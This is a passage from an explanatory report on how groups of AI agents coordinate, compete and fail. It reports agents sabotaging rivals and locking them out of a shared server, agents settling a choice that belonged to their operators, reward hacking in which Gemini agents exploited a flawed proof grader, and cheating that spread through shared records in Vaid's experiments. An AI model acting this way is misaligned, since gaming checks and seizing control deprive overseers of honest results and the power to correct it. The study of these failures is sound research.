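It also measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic took the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent would score zero if no other agent worked on its files.

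The proportion of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, their agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes to the same files, then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and even its agents did not share much. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of coordination, since agents that never edit the same file cannot make conflicting changes to it.

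Anthropic tried three prompts. One only told the agents to form teams, another specified teams such as programming and play testing, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players. This is not strong evidence against orchestration, because a chief that exists only in a prompt cannot stop another agent from starting something else, whereas a worker in a coding tool gets its only job from the manager. Differences in quality are also hard to see when all the games are bad.

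Better merging software may help even when the model stays the same. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.6 left most of its pull requests open. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* paired the same model with a system called STORM.

With STORM, agents deal with each conflict as it arises, while the reasoning behind the change is still in context. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reports that groups solved 7, 8 and 10 of 16 repositories when the maximum number of agents was 2, 4 and 8, respectively. Simple repositories got only two agents whatever the maximum. Eight agents are far fewer than 80, so it remains open whether STORM would help the largest groups.

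### When more agents help

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of group, and their results suggest why the flaw search went better than the game. In the independent design, agents worked alone and the software joined their answers without comparing them. The centralised design had an orchestrator, and in the decentralised design the agents debated as equals. The hybrid design had an orchestrator and also allowed some direct messages between workers. The table shows how far the best and worst groups scored above or below the single agent, as a percentage of its score.

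| Task | Single agent's score | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A centralised group nevertheless assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could see.

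Every design had the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so tokens used for coordination were not available for the task. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, at about 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid group took 44.3, at about 110 tokens per turn.

The most reliable predictor was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents usually lowered the score. This rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That caution is sensible, because the study used only six benchmarks and models as old as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rule also concerns tasks with a maximum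 score. A search for flaws has no known maximum, so adding agents may continue to uncover more flaws.

Kim and colleagues estimated that errors were amplified 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised groups. They based these figures on the tokens in records of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

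Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents. Groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised groups running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that performance rose and then fell as groups grew, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents. On software projects, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. Total token use still rose as groups grew, and low token use per agent does not mean that the software is good.

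Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a much larger gain, from a research system at Anthropic that beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But the system used 3.75 times as many tokens, so this is not the equal-budget comparison that *PACE* calls for.

### Agents that choose alike

In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave agents no guidance on subject matter, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures,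 even though they could talk to each other.

Identical agents often make the same choice without any contact. The model, the prompt and the surrounding software determine how likely each choice is, so the probabilities are the same for every agent. If each agent has a 60% chance of picking a certain name, about 18 out of 30 will pick it. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different models, but still less than among people.

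Shared mistakes are harder to fix than duplicate branch names, because a second agent that reviews the work may miss the same things as the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

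A formula from survey statistics shows how much this limits the value of extra opinions. If the errors of any two agents have correlation r, then N agents are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot whether a group will hit a ceiling like this or whether further agents will keep adding independent evidence.

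Acting alike can also undermine a strategy that would work if only one agent used it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could exchange messages. In the earlier example of two sellers, a seller that undercuts alone earns 5, but if its copy undercuts in the same round, each earns 1. Acting alike can also help agents at other people's expense, as in Anthropic's pricing game, where the agents matched each other's prices.

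### Overload on delayed information

Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the ratio shows that requests were wasted but not whether any work was lost.

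The incentive resembles the prisoner's dilemma. If the system picks requests at random, an agent that sends ten times as many as each of the others improves its chances of being picked. Once all the agents do the same, their chances return to what they were, and the system has ten times as many requests to handle. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but notes that success would depend on the prompts and the model.

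A group can also overload one resource while another stands idle. In the late 1980s Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart developed a model of this for what they called computational ecosystems. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, defines these as large distributed systems in which agents make choices at different times, using local information that may be uncertain or out of date. For two resources, Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equation as

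df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

Here f is the fraction of agents using the first resource, α is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, and ρ is the probability that an agent prefers the first resource when it reconsiders. If 60% of agents use the first resource but those that reconsider choose it only half the time, f falls. f stops changing when it equals ρ.

The preference depends on what each resource pays:

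ρ = ½ × [1 + erf((G₁ − G₂) ÷ 2σ)]

G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs, which depend on how many agents use each resource, and σ is the agents' uncertainty about those payoffs. The function erf rises in an S shape from −1 to 1, so equal payoffs give ρ = ½ and a clear advantage for the first resource gives ρ near 1. To include delay, the model calculates the payoffs from the value of f a time τ earlier.

Suppose 100 agents use two identical servers, 60 on A and 40 on B, and all of them prefer whichever server was emptier in the last report. While A is busier, no agent prefers it (ρ = 0). If every agent reconsiders in every round (α = 1), all 60 agents on A move to B, leaving A empty. In the next round all 100 move to A, and the swings never stop. Each agent has an accurate report of the previous round but does not know what the others are about to do.

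Now let each of the 60 agents move with probability one sixth (α = 1/6). On average ten move, and the loads become 50 and 50. The actual number varies by chance, typically by about three. One sixth is the right probability only for this gap, though. If agents go on using it when the loads are nearly equal, about nine leave the slightly busier server each time, and the loads swing between roughly 55–45 and 45–55. It is better to scale the probability to the gap:

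probability of moving = (busier load − emptier load) ÷ (2 × busier load)

For loads of 60 and 40 this gives 20 ÷ 120, or one sixth. For 52 and 48 it gives 4 ÷ 104, or about 4%.

Delay can make even the cautious rule overshoot. If the report is one round late, it still shows 60 and 40 after the loads have reached 50 and 50. Another sixth of the agents on A then leave, and the loads become about 42 and 58.

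With the payoffs Youssefmir and Huberman use, 75% of agents would settle on the first resource if all were perfectly informed. With the uncertainty in their example, the balance point is about 70%. The equation implies that a small disturbance near that point dies out if the agents' information is fresh, but grows if the information is older than about 0.6 times the average time between an agent's decisions. The delays in their example are at least five times that average, so the equation predicts large swings.

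Agents running the same language model can all choose the same server and leave another idle. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent in a group of 16 one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In 12 of the groups, the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In every one of these groups, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten whose jobs weren't processed moved to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. Each group completed 14 jobs in three rounds, while a central planner could have finished all 16 in two.

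Without the request counts, most agents that missed out tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. But the counts helped in another test, in which A recovered from an outage before the official status report showed it. Agents could see the recovery from a successful request in the counts. Groups running Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 19.8% of deadlines with the counts and 74.0% without them.

### What damps the swings

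Vaguer information damps the swings, because agents that are unsure of the payoffs do not all react to a small difference between them. It also worsens the balance, because as uncertainty grows in the equation, the agents move towards an even split, regardless of how much each resource can handle.

Hogg and Huberman proposed making the agents different from each other. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) describes a reward mechanism that increases the share of agents using effective strategies. In the version that Youssefmir and Huberman studied, a strategy can be a choice of how old a report to use, and an agent that reconsiders picks strategy s with probability

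payoff earned by agents using s ÷ payoff earned by all agents

In one example, 99% of agents start with the same one of 100 strategies, and the loads swing wildly. The swings die away as the agents spread across strategies, because agents using load reports of different ages do not all react at once. When loads rise and fall in a regular cycle, an old report can predict the next load better than a recent one.

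In simulations with 5,000 agents, Youssefmir and Huberman saw sudden bursts of instability interrupt periods of steady load. Many different mixes of strategies keep the loads steady, so agents can drift from one mix to another without any visible effect until they reach one that makes the loads swing again. The rewards then gradually restore order. When agents switch strategies more often, the bursts end sooner but also happen more often.

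A designer can also build in permanent differences between agents. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* compares giving agents different preferences for the resources with giving them different costs of switching. In the idealised case of infinitely many agents, different preferences move the equilibrium away from the best one, but different switching costs do not move it. In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao found that random differences in agents' initial preferences reduced harmful crowding in minority games, where agents do well by being on the less crowded side.

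*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that using a mixture of models increased overload when resources were scarce, as did letting agents learn from experience. An example shows one way diversity could have this effect. Suppose a resource can serve 10 of 100 agents. If the group is diverse and about half the agents try to use the resource each time, they will overload it every time. If the agents all act the same way and try half the time, they will overload it only half the time, though more severely, with 100 agents instead of about 50. Spreading agents out helps when there is enough capacity for them somewhere.

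Ezaki and colleagues tested a simple way to make identical agents differ. Nine agents had one round left before their deadline, and all saw a record showing that server A was working again. Server A could still take six jobs and server B two, so the best possible total was eight, for example if seven agents chose A and two chose B. If all nine chose A, the total was six.

Identical agents that choose independently cannot reliably reach eight jobs. Their best average is 7.40, when each picks A with probability 0.74. The Nash equilibrium is slightly worse, at 7.29 jobs with a probability of 0.81, because each agent considers only its own chance of success. Four of the five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested did worse still, since nearly every agent chose A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead chose the smaller server too often, sending it 147 of 216 requests. Haiku's agents still all chose A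 after being told that nine of them remained.

The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
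| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns come from the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when the whole group had the same number, and 158 times when the numbers differed. Agents in a group tended to make the same choice when they shared a number, but made different choices when their numbers differed. In a related test, Sol's agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher.

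Luna and Haiku largely ignored the numbers, so they needed instructions. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A, Sol and Haiku obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. The remaining loss came from chance variation in how many agents in each group had numbers below 0.22. An incomplete rule that left the other agents free to choose lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of those agents also chose B. A central planner that knew the capacities would send two agents to B and complete eight jobs.

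### Three incompatible instructions

Splitting up works only if some division lets all the agents do their jobs. Anthropic also tested a case with no such division, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had instructions to rewrite the same Python program on the same server, each in a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

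All the models quickly treated the interference as deliberate. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own. Many runs ended when one agent locked the others out of the server, and others ended when all but one gave up. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

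The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. On a live system, a lockout like this could cause damage before the agent reversed it. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action faster.

In many of the successful runs, agents left each other notes, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This was peaceful, but the agents had made a decision that was up to the people who gave the instructions.

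Ordinary software locks could prevent much of the fighting by letting only one agent at a time change the server, provided the agents lacked permission to remove the lock. The second agent would have to stop and report the clash before changing anything, although the lock would not determine which language to use.

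## A hundred agents proving theorems: how cheating and whistleblowing spread

The three agents that fought over a server had incompatible instructions, but groups can also go wrong when every agent has the same instructions, including one not to cheat. In September 2026 six researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Davide Paglieri, described a group of 100 agents in which cheating spread in under half an hour. This was reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had set out to study how agents collaborate, not to test for cheating.

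The agents ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their job was to prove 71 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. The statements ranged from simple problems to unsolved conjectures, as Clark notes in issue 472 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. Agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library, where the system copied every proof file the grader accepted.

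Under the prompt's rules, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to get around the check would earn "zero credit". Only the grader enforced these rules, so they were only as strong as its ability to distinguish false proofs from real ones.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had honestly proved 37 of the 71 statements, or about one every 90 seconds. The agent prover-theta then found that the grader would accept certain false proofs. Over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the remaining 34 statements, about one every 48 seconds, even though these were presumably the hardest.

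DeepMind had built the library to spread good techniques, but it spread the cheating method just as effectively. Agents that opened it to learn from accepted work found false proofs, worked out why the grader had accepted them, and saved the method in their own notes. Later they also shared it in messages. Most of the spread was stigmergy, meaning that agents influenced each other indirectly, in this case through the accepted files they left in the library.

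The scoring put honest agents at a disadvantage. Once the grader accepted a proof, the system permanently locked that statement to the agent that had submitted it. The lock prevented duplicated work, but it rewarded speed above everything else. An agent halfway through a real proof got nothing if the grader accepted another agent's false one first. The lock also made the grader's mistakes permanent, because nobody could replace a false proof with a real one.

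### Who cheated and who objected

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Nine were exploiters, which ignored the rule outright. Five were converts, which held back at first and then cheated. Another 24 were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and tried to warn others or report the problem. The remaining 62 never noticed the flaw and kept working on real proofs until no statements were left.

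The 14 agents that cheated were a small share of the group, partly because most agents never knew about the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 37% used it.

The converts' notes suggest two reasons for the change. They had seen false proofs pass without penalty, and one agent concluded that the threat in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing statements they had worked on to agents that put in a fraction of the effort. Clark quotes the researchers, who describe agents giving up on honest work after their real proofs were repeatedly "sniped".

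The whistleblowers used every channel they had. Prover-beta checked the library, told three other agents privately that the proofs were fake, filed bug reports and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho built a test file to confirm the flaw, declined to exploit the flaw, posted a public warning, reported the problem and quit the run. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. The groups overlapped somewhat, since some converts also submitted proposals to fix the grader.

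None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over. The agents had no way to dispute a claimed solution, remove a false proof from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. A whistleblower could only ask others to stop, and any agent that agreed would lose more statements to agents that kept cheating.

The library and the message board also made the fraud visible to the agents that objected. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed this audit without preventing the cheating. But it would probably have slowed the cheating, since agents were learning the method from the library. A sound grader would have stopped this outbreak, but Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing the grader is not enough, because agents look for flaws faster and more persistently than people can patch them. They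 propose graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources.

### The limits of a case study

The run shows that cheating can start and spread in a group without anyone planting it, and that some agents will object without being asked. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs. The exact shares are less certain, because one or two agents behaving differently would noticeably change a group of five converts.

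Working out what caused the cheating is harder, because the agents had several reasons to cheat at once: an example to copy, evidence that the grader would accept it, a threat that nobody carried out, and a shrinking supply of problems. The researchers also didn't choose which agents would see a false proof. Those that studied the library closely may have been the ones that were stuck, and so more tempted to cheat. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, raises a similar doubt about agents in use elsewhere that opened channels nobody had given them, since those that found such a channel were probably already looking for a way to cheat.

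The number of whistleblowers could also be misleading, because agents may object more readily when they suspect a test. One whistleblower, prover-phi, wrote that the organisers had planted the problems to test whether agents would exploit them, though it was wrong about the organisers' purpose.

### Planting a cheat on purpose

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) addressed causation by controlling what each agent saw. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments and recorded the design, sample size and predictions for each before it began.

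The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, and a test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. Correct code returns 5 and fails. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returns 6 for exactly those inputs. The instructions forbade this and told agents that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why.

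In most of the experiments, the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software marked the code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

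Comparing 7% with 94% overstates the effect of the example, because the teams' instructions also had an extra sentence, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence was enough to start the cheating, since a third of the team agents (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

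A better comparison comes from an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example of an accepted cheat had a large effect on every model in the table, and further examples added much less. Pooling ten comparisons, Vaid estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, which would raise an agent's chance of cheating from 7% to about 90%. Another pooling method gives a factor of 63, which would raise that chance to about 83%.

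The effect appeared in all five OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. In all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid thinks the model could probably have written the cheat, since it had found the fault. Zero cheats in 84 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The result also can't be extended to Anthropic's models in general, because in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

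Vaid counts 20,111 agents across the experiments, but this counts each agent once for every round it played. The largest experiment had 2,292 agents and adds 9,167 to the total. About 80% of the total ran on Luna, including every agent in the experiments on networks, new tasks and an AI reviewer, so the findings from those experiments are based on a single model.

### Copying a rejected cheat

Vaid predicted that the word "accepted" would drive the copying, and tested this by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

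Most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved just one of 172 cheats. Each cheat then appeared in another agent's record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated too. A reviewer can therefore catch almost every cheat without stopping cheating from spreading, if the code stays where other agents can read it. Deleting rejected code might work better, but Vaid has not tested that.

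Telling agents that the record was only for information made little difference. With that note, 80% of GPT-4.1's agents cheated, compared with 86% without it. Telling agents that the test was faulty reduced cheating more, from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the effect mostly stayed within a conversation. A note that explained a working exploit might influence a fresh agent more, and prover-theta had saved such a note for future runs.

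### Permission or a method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Seeing a cheat accepted may lead agents to think that cheating is tolerated, even though the instructions forbid it. It may also show them how to cheat, since the accepted code passes a test that every correct solution fails. Three of the experiments with Luna help to separate these explanations.

| | No cheat in view | Cheat in view |
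|---|---|---|
| No information about acceptance | 6% (4 of 68) | 64% (54 of 84) |
| Told that passing code is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) | 96% (81 of 84) |

The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, and in the bottom right cell the cheat was also labelled as accepted in the record. Still, each factor had a large effect on its own. Information about acceptance raised cheating by 38 percentage points when there was nothing to copy, and only the permission explanation can account for that increase. A visible cheat raised it by 58 points when the record contained no sign of approval.

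Vaid favours permission as the explanation. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Vaid also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, one of the open models, for the pattern of activity that appeared when it was told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This is weak support because the margins of error overlap.

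An example of a cheat may draw an agent's attention to an option it would otherwise have passed over. Agents copied cheats marked as rejected, which is hard to explain if they copied because they thought cheating was allowed. The results also don't fit well with the idea that agents needed examples to learn how to cheat. Nearly half of those that received only the sentence about acceptance devised a cheat on their own, so many already had the ability.

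The effect may not depend on teammates. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated again, compared with all 84 when the same cheat appeared as a teammate's work. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents more often (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). In the first experiment, showing lone agents a cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating only from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

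Correcting the label would be enough if permission were the whole cause, but if the example matters in its own right, a designer also has to keep the code away from other agents. DeepMind's library combined permission with example, because a file entered it only after the grader had accepted it, and every agent could then read how the file worked.

### From neighbour to neighbour

Agents in a large organisation see only some of each other's work. Vaid modelled this with 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Nothing was labelled "accepted". Each network contained one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code. The other 191 were free to do either.

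Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose in every round, from 11% just after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. The experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

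The planted cheat cannot have caused most of the early cheating. At most six of the 191 free agents in a network (about 3%) could see it, yet 11% cheated in the next round. Vaid ran another experiment and found that honest failures can also prompt cheating. When agents saw six teammates submit honest code that failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Group size did not seem to matter, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty.

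On the second problem, no agent cheated, despite the planted cheater. This problem accounted for 3,055 of the experiment's 9,167 agents, by Vaid's count. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from only one of the two programming problems.

### Warnings and the power to undo

DeepMind's whistleblowers could warn others only after the grader had accepted false proofs. Vaid's experiments suggest that this put them at a serious disadvantage. In one test, agents saw an unlabeled record in which one of six teammates had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When an honest teammate posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 cheated. After two such warnings, 2 did.

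After the same kind of warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, but 20% did if the cheat was unlabelled. In the networks, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. A message from the cheater endorsing its own method had no effect.

Where agents see the objection may also matter. In one experiment, an honest agent left a note in the record, above its own code, explaining why it had given up on the task. Still, 78 of the 84 agents that read this record copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note.

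Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Vaid also suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance, which DeepMind's whistleblowers lacked.

A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, gave agents that power. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* reports that the researchers ran more than 200 simulations, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but with most agents using newer Gemini 4 models. Without the new tools, 44% to 50% of proofs were false, similar to the 34 of 71 in the earlier run. With them, the group retracted every false proof and expelled every agent responsible, without punishing any honest ones. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor each other.

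In these simulations, juries of other agents decided penalties. When about half the group belonged to a coordinated dishonest bloc, the bloc could take over the juries and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted such takeovers better.

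## Robots and programs bidding for tasks

The theorem-proving agents picked their own problems, and the first to get a proof accepted took the credit. An auction decides who will do a task before anyone starts on it. The classic design is the Contract Net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980 with a network of sensors as the example. It is the announce-and-bid scheme that Malone and Crowston describe. Each task goes through four steps:

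1. A manager agent announces the task to possible contractors.
2. Contractors that want the task send bids.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, so one agent may be a contractor for one job and a manager for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same steps for language-model agents, which state in their bids how long the task will take, how confident they are and what resources they need.

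If a manager announces a task to 100 agents and all of them reply, that task takes 202 messages, including the award and the report. *COALESCE* (2025) lists congestion in large systems and crude handling of failed tasks as weaknesses. In Smith's version, a contractor that drops a task faces no penalty, so a selfish agent could bid on everything and finish only the best-paid jobs. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed that the parties agree in advance on a price for backing out.

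Managers also award tasks before they know which tasks will arrive later. Suppose a fast agent needs 5 minutes for task X and a slow one needs 6, so the fast agent wins X. A minute later task Y arrives, which would take the fast agent 5 minutes and the slow one 30. Y waits for the fast agent and finishes at minute 10. If the slow agent had taken X, both tasks would have finished by minute 6.

### Two robots and three errands

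When all the tasks are known at the start, agents can take other tasks into account when bidding on one. Roboticists often use a sequential single-item auction. In each round, every robot bids on every remaining task, and the robot with the lowest bid wins that task.

Suppose two robots stand on a line at 0 and 10, with errands at 4, 6 and 9. Each robot bids the distance that an errand would add to its route. In each cell, the first bid comes from the robot at 0 and the second from the robot at 10.

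| | Errand at 4 | Errand at 6 | Errand at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 9 and 1 |
| Round 2 | 4 and 5 | 6 and 3 | – |
| Round 3 | 4 and 2 | – | – |

The robot at 10 wins all three errands with bids of 1, 3 and 2, and travels a total distance of 6. Its bids for the errand at 4 fall from 6 to 2 because each errand it wins brings it closer. If the robots had bid only once, the robot at 0 would have won the errand at 4, and the total would have been 8.

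The plan with a total distance of 8 may still be better. If each robot moves one unit of distance per unit of time, the two robots finish at time 4, while the robot working alone finishes at time 6. The auction will produce the faster plan if each robot bids the full length of its route, including the new errand. The robot at 10 then bids 6 for the errand at 4, and the robot at 0 wins it with a bid of 4. Bidding added distance therefore suits an owner who wants to save battery power, while bidding full route length suits one who wants the errands finished sooner.

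In 2005 Michail Lagoudakis and colleagues proved limits on how much worse such auctions can do than the best possible allocation. If each robot bids the distance a task would add to its route, total travel is at most twice the minimum. If each robot bids the full length of its route with the task included, the finishing time is at most 2n times the best possible for n robots. A third bidding rule, meant to reduce the average wait per task, keeps that average within 2m² times the best possible for m tasks. The guarantee for total travel is useful, but the guarantee for finishing time is loose, since with ten robots it allows a time 20 times the best possible.

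Much of the loss arises because the auction never reassigns an errand once it has been awarded. If the same robots face errands at 4.9 and −5, the robot at 0 narrowly wins the errand at 4.9, with a bid of 4.9 against 5.1. It then wins the other errand too, because its rival is 15 away, and travels 14.8 in total. If each robot had taken one errand, they would have travelled 10.1 in total. Bids on every combination of errands would let the auctioneer find the best division, but 20 errands have more than a million combinations.

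### Rewarding honest bids

If the buyer pays the winning bid, an agent working for someone other than the buyer may gain by overstating its costs. In 1961 William Vickrey analysed an auction that removes this incentive. The lowest bidder wins, but the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid.

If a job would cost an agent 5, bidding 5 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. If the best rival bids 8, the agent receives 8 with any winning bid, so bidding more than 5 gains nothing and could lose the job. If the best rival bids 4, the agent can win only by bidding less than 4, and would then receive 4 for work that costs 5.

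The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this to many tasks at once. The auctioneer chooses the division of tasks with the lowest total reported cost, and pays each agent

others' total cost if the agent had stayed away − others' total cost in the chosen division

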